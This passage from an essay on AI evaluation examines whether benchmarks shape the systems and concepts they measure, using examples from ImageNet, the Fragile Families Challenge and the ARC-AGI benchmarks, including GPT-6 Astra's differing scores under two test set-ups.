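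He compares the process to Ian Hacking's looping effect, in which a classification helps bring about what it describes. Hacking's best-known examples concern people, who, unlike quarks, can change their behavior in response to how they are classified. Someone who receives a psychiatric diagnosis may learn how people with that diagnosis are supposed to behave, and become more like them or try hard not to. Doctors may then have to revise their description of the disorder, which affects the next patients.

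A similar loop can occur without a language model being aware of its label, because its developers read the scores and change the next version. The loop may also be tighter than in Hacking's cases, where a patient can resist a diagnosis, because developers can keep adjusting a model until it fits the metric.

It is hard to tell whether metrics distort people's ideas about AI when the metrics also shape the systems. Suppose developers train a system to match reference translations, and someone who has read about its scores expects it to choose the most conventional wording. That expectation comes from the metric, and it is accurate because the metric also shaped the system. Psychologists did not use their statistical tools to build the minds they described, but AI developers do use metrics to build systems, so a good fit between a belief and a system may only show that the same metric shaped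 both.

However, while training can make a system match reference translations, it can't make that the only requirement of a good translation. A reader who doesn't know French still needs to find out what the French text said.

### How strong is the argument?

The first three premises are plausible, and earlier evidence supports the third. The fourth makes the argument circular, and Kalaitzidis supports it least. His main evidence is a close reading of a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for systems that learn autonomously. They complain that today's systems learn essentially nothing once people start using them. They propose judging better systems by how many attempts the systems need to learn a new task, compared with people, and how many hours of exposure the systems need to learn a language as well as a child.

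Kalaitzidis objects that a system could pass both tests without learning in the way the proposal's own sources describe. One of these is cybernetics, a mid-twentieth-century field in which learning meant constant correction through feedback from the surroundings. To test for that, he would interrupt the feedback and see whether learning suffered.

Dupoux and his colleagues could reply that a machine that learns a language from as little exposure as a child does has learned it, whatever its internal mechanism. Kalaitzidis thinks this reply confuses the result with the ability. He has a point where the mechanism affects how the system performs in new conditions, since a system that learns well in one setting may fail in another. If the mechanism made no difference under any conditions, it is hard to see why anyone who wants a capable system should care about it.

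Criticising one proposal can't show that benchmarks changed how a field understands learning. That would require comparing what researchers meant by "learning" before and after they adopted a benchmark. The interviews with researchers who distinguished solving a dataset from solving the problem behind it are evidence against the fourth premise, at least as a claim about what people think when asked.

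Another objection is that aiming at a score can produce real skill. Researchers adopted several techniques for training neural networks, such as dropout and batch normalization, because they improved results on ImageNet. In 2024, John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for models that predict the shapes of proteins, which had far outperformed earlier methods on a long-running benchmark called CASP. A protein has the same shape however scientists score their predictions, so a better score meant that the predictions were closer to the real shapes.

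This suggests that the circularity argument applies more to some abilities than to others. An experiment can show that the system that scores highest on a benchmark got a protein's shape wrong. There is no equivalent experiment for general intelligence, and people have to decide what the term means before they can design a test.

Image recognition lies somewhere in between. For years, researchers developed models using the same ImageNet test pictures, so the best models might have been fitted to those pictures. Recht and colleagues (2019) checked this by collecting new pictures the same way. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* reports that the models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new pictures but kept the same ranking.

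The drop was smaller for the newer, more accurate models. If the models had adapted to the old test, the newer ones should have had the largest drop, because their designers had had more time to learn from earlier results. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to slight differences between the old and new pictures. The newer models' smaller drop is good evidence that years of competition had produced progress beyond the original test pictures.

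The new test doesn't show that the progress was in recognising what is in a picture, because it kept the old definition of success. ImageNet gives each picture a single label, although about a fifth of the pictures could reasonably have several. To allow for this, the contest accepted five guesses per picture. If the official label is "miniature schnauzer", a program gets full marks for guessing that breed along with a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan, but no marks for guessing two other kinds of schnauzer and other things that are in the picture.

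When a later team had experts give each picture all the labels that fitted, the differences between models shrank. Some of the models' apparent gains may therefore have come from learning which of several correct labels ImageNet's creators would have chosen. A new test set labelled by the same rule can't reveal this.

Rankings aren't always stable either. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers used surveys of families to try to predict how their children were doing at age 15. When they drew repeated samples from the test data, a different model ranked first at predicting school grades in more than half of the samples. All the models had predicted grades poorly, so small chance differences were enough to change the winner.

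### Scoring how fast a system learns

To address training for the test, François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead of scoring the skills it already has. A developer can produce almost any particular skill with enough training, so that skill is weak evidence that the system could learn a different one. If a system learns unfamiliar tasks from little experience, its success can't be due to practice on them.

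His first benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids, each with its own rule. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores stayed below 20 percent until 2024. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

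The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now believes that developers have trained their models for both benchmarks, deliberately or not. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how this could happen. A model invents new puzzles of the same type and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and developers train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of such puzzles, few of the official ones are really unfamiliar to the model.

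When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with instructions that didn't mention colours or the benchmark's name. But its written reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC uses for those numbers. This is strong evidence that its training data included ARC material, so models could apparently prepare in advance for a test meant to measure learning. The evidence doesn't show how much the material raised the model's score.

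ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Most of the games are private, and the designers made them deliberately unlike the public ones. The score for each completed level is

level score = (h / a)²

where *h* is the number of actions that a typical successful person needed and *a* is the number that the AI used. There is a limit on the credit for beating people. An AI that uses twice as many actions as a person gets 25 percent for the level, and one that uses ten times as many gets 1 percent.

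Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last is worth five fifteenths. Suppose an AI matches people on the first three levels, uses twice as many actions as they do on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. It gets a quarter of the credit for the fourth level and none for the fifth, so it scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or 47 percent, despite completing 80 percent of the levels.

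This formula narrows an older idea of intelligence as efficient learning. A learner can be efficient in many ways, such as by using less time or computation or by taking fewer risks. *ARC-AGI-3* reduces them all to the number of actions, which it calls an "opinionated decision". An earlier report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. When efficiency is measured only in actions, a model loses no marks however long it reasons between moves, and nothing it learned in training counts as experience.

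The human standard also needs some interpretation. The foundation says people can solve all of the games, but it admitted a game if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. The standard for each level is based only on people who completed that level.

### Two scores for the same model

The best language models did extremely badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. Before the full release, *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reported that a program that systematically explored each game's possible states did much better than leading language models. When the full benchmark came out, the highest score was 0.5 percent, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

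Some of the failures depended on the software around the model, called a scaffold, so they did not by themselves show that these models could hardly learn anything new. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game when it used a scaffold that researchers had designed while studying a few of the public games. On another game it scored 0 with or without the scaffold. The foundation took this as evidence that special scaffolds bring in human knowledge of particular games, and decided not to use them for official scores.

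OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) then reported that more general settings mattered too. The company's model GPT-5.6 Sol did better when it kept its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the two settings.

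In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for OpenAI's next flagship under both arrangements. In the Standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter set-up also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long histories. ARC Prize ran each version with different amounts of reasoning effort:

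| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The usually quoted scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, are the best from each column, so they come from different effort settings. Preserving the model's reasoning raised scores more than any increase in effort did. With effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter set-up than at maximum effort in the Standard one.

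The higher score is the relevant one for someone who wants to know whether Astra can master unfamiliar games with the features that OpenAI provides. Unlike the scaffold that helped Claude Opus 4.6, these features are not strategies for particular games. Human players also remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the Standard set-up imposes a restriction on the model that they didn't face. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes, and that only a common set-up allows a fair comparison between companies.

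Using the two scores interchangeably leads to mistakes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW in its own coverage, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8 percent came from the Standard set-up, where Astra scored 62.7 percent, so the improvement is still eightfold when both models use the same set-up.

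Astra learned more efficiently than people when measured by number of actions, but far less efficiently when measured by cost. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter set-up, it used fewer actions than the human standard on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. But its 99.9 percent run cost $18,817. If the set still contained the 55 games it had in April, that is about $340 per game, while ARC Prize had paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one finished.

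ARC Prize had expected that action efficiency would still separate people from machines after machines could finish the games. It now reports that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as people do. If this pattern holds, counting completed levels would rank the leading models much as the efficiency score does, and the efficiency formula would mainly penalise programs that search blindly.

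### Does Astra's score show that it can learn?

Astra's result is better evidence of general learning than a high score on ARC-AGI-1 would be, because the games were private and differed from the public ones. The main doubt is whether OpenAI had trained Astra on large numbers of similar games, which ARC Prize's report on Astra doesn't discuss. The foundation's rules are meant to discount, as far as possible, scores that come from preparing for the benchmark. It can refuse to use a special scaffold, but it can't inspect a company's training data.

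The reaction to the result also bears on the circularity argument. When the benchmark came out, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. About six months later, scores had risen from below 1 percent to near the maximum. OpenAI's launch page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that it had effectively reached human parity "on the benchmark". The foundation called this meaningful progress but did not claim that Astra was AGI, and it had said when the benchmark was released that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

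After Astra satisfied their benchmark, these researchers pointed out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and began to plan tests of open-ended innovation. If they had come to understand intelligence as whatever the benchmark detects, they should have concluded that Astra had it. Their concept of intelligence diverged from the metric, which is the opposite of what we would expect from Kalaitzidis's fourth premise.

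Their position has its own weakness, which is that no single score could establish that a system is generally intelligent. The foundation says that its benchmarks measure the remaining gap between AI and human-level intelligence, and that this gap is by definition a moving target. A low score is then evidence that AI falls short, but a high score is a reason to write another test. The best evidence of general intelligence would be repeated failure to devise new tests that are easy for people but hard for AI systems.

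### Evidence that would tell the difference

The most obvious check is to test a system on new tasks. The organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge scored predictions against unreleased survey answers, so no one could have fitted a model to those answers. Evaluators of AI systems can write new questions after a model's training ends. The history of ARC-AGI shows that new questions of a familiar type are not enough, because developers can train on the type. The tasks should also require something that earlier tests did not.

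A lower score on fresh tasks is hard to interpret by itself, since the new tasks may be harder, as the new ImageNet pictures seem to have been. To check, evaluators can give both the old and new tasks to people. If a model's score falls from 90 to 70 percent and people's scores fall by about as much, the new tasks are probably harder. If people do equally well on both, the model's old score probably depended on something specific to the old tasks.

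Altered questions can help to identify what produced a good score. Jo and Wilson point out that most benchmarks word each question in only one way, and that the same few people often write all of them. A model may therefore do well partly because it suits those writers' style. An evaluator can alter questions in the two ways used in Harding and Sharadin's test for trying, making one change that should affect the answer and one that shouldn't. A system that relies on the original wording or a memorised answer will fail at least one of these checks. Developers can train on altered questions too, so passing doesn't prove a general ability, but it rules out some of the other explanations for a good score.

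Kalaitzidis wants alterations that target the mechanism, such as interrupting the feedback that a system supposedly learns from. He says researchers should reject his method if ordinary benchmarks predict how systems behave in genuinely new conditions at least as well as tests designed around mechanisms do. This is a fair test, but he doesn't report having run it.

A system's results in real use provide a standard separate from the metric. Some researchers think benchmarks should mainly predict these results, including failures, accidents and user satisfaction. Jo and Wilson agree that such results matter most in the end, but think that explaining what a score predicts and why still requires a theory of capability. User satisfaction can also become a training target, as votes on Chatbot Arena did, so it is safer to look at outcomes that developers aren't training for.

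An evaluator could test translation systems by giving patients translated instructions for taking a medicine and counting how many take the wrong dose in a supervised exercise. If systems with higher scores lead to fewer mistakes, the score tracks something it didn't create. If scores rise and the mistakes don't fall, Goodhart's law is enough to explain the result. If the circularity argument is also right, researchers who work with the metric every day would see the patients' mistakes and still consider the higher-scoring translations better.
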